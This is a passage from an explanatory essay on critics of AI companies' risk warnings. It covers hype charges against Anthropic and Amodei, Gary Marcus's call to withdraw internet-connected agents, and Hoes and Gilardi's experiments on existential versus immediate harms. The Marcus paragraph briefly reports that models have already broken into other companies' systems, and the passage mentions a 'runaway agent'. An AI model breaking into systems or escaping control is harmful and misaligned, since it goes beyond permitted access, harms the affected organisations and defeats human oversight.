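Some critics object that both the hope and the fear make AI companies seem more important than they are. According to Fortune, skeptics see the industry's warnings as part of an effort to make its products seem all-powerful. Quartz read *The Adolescence of Technology* as partly a "positioning statement" and counted 12 uses of the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down, and was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market while preparing to sell shares. Even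 if Amodei's concern is sincere, Karpf doesn't want him to decide the pace.

Coxon, who had given up his job, anticipated the charge and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Amodei replies that Anthropic has kept studying risks and asking for regulation even though critics accuse it of hype, "doomerism" and trying to write rules that suit itself. The training delay supports him a little, since it slowed the company down. However, Lotz notes that Amodei announced it less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when a reputation for prudence was very valuable. Outsiders would find it hard to determine the motive, but Karpf's objection doesn't depend on it, because even a sincere chief executive has a financial interest in how fast his rivals are allowed to go.

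Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, thinks that some of the alarm may be public relations but that some reflects real fear (*Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, 2026). He cares less about how "powerful" the models are than about whether people can control them and whether they have free access to the internet. He wants the companies to withdraw agents with internet access until those agents are safe. People can agree with this without believing that AGI is near, because the models that broke into other companies' systems already exist.

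Other critics say that talk of AGI distracts from harm that AI is doing now. One of the experts in Field's survey thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another worried about slow damage to society through fake news, growing inequality and autonomous weapons. People who hold this view may believe AGI is possible and still think that a regulator with ten inspectors should send them to check the systems that employers and banks use today.

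In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, on whether concern about existential risks from AI crowds out concern about its immediate harms. Those who read about existential risks became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more than catastrophe throughout. This counts against the idea that the public can worry about only one kind of harm. The experiments are weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time, and funders, who have limited money.

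Insiders can reply that some measures help with both current harms and catastrophic risks. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and a court could apply that rule to a biased hiring tool as well as to a runaway agent. His other proposals are more specialized. For example, evaluators working inside Anthropic to check how it trains its next model won't find out whether a bank's software unfairly rejects loan applicants.
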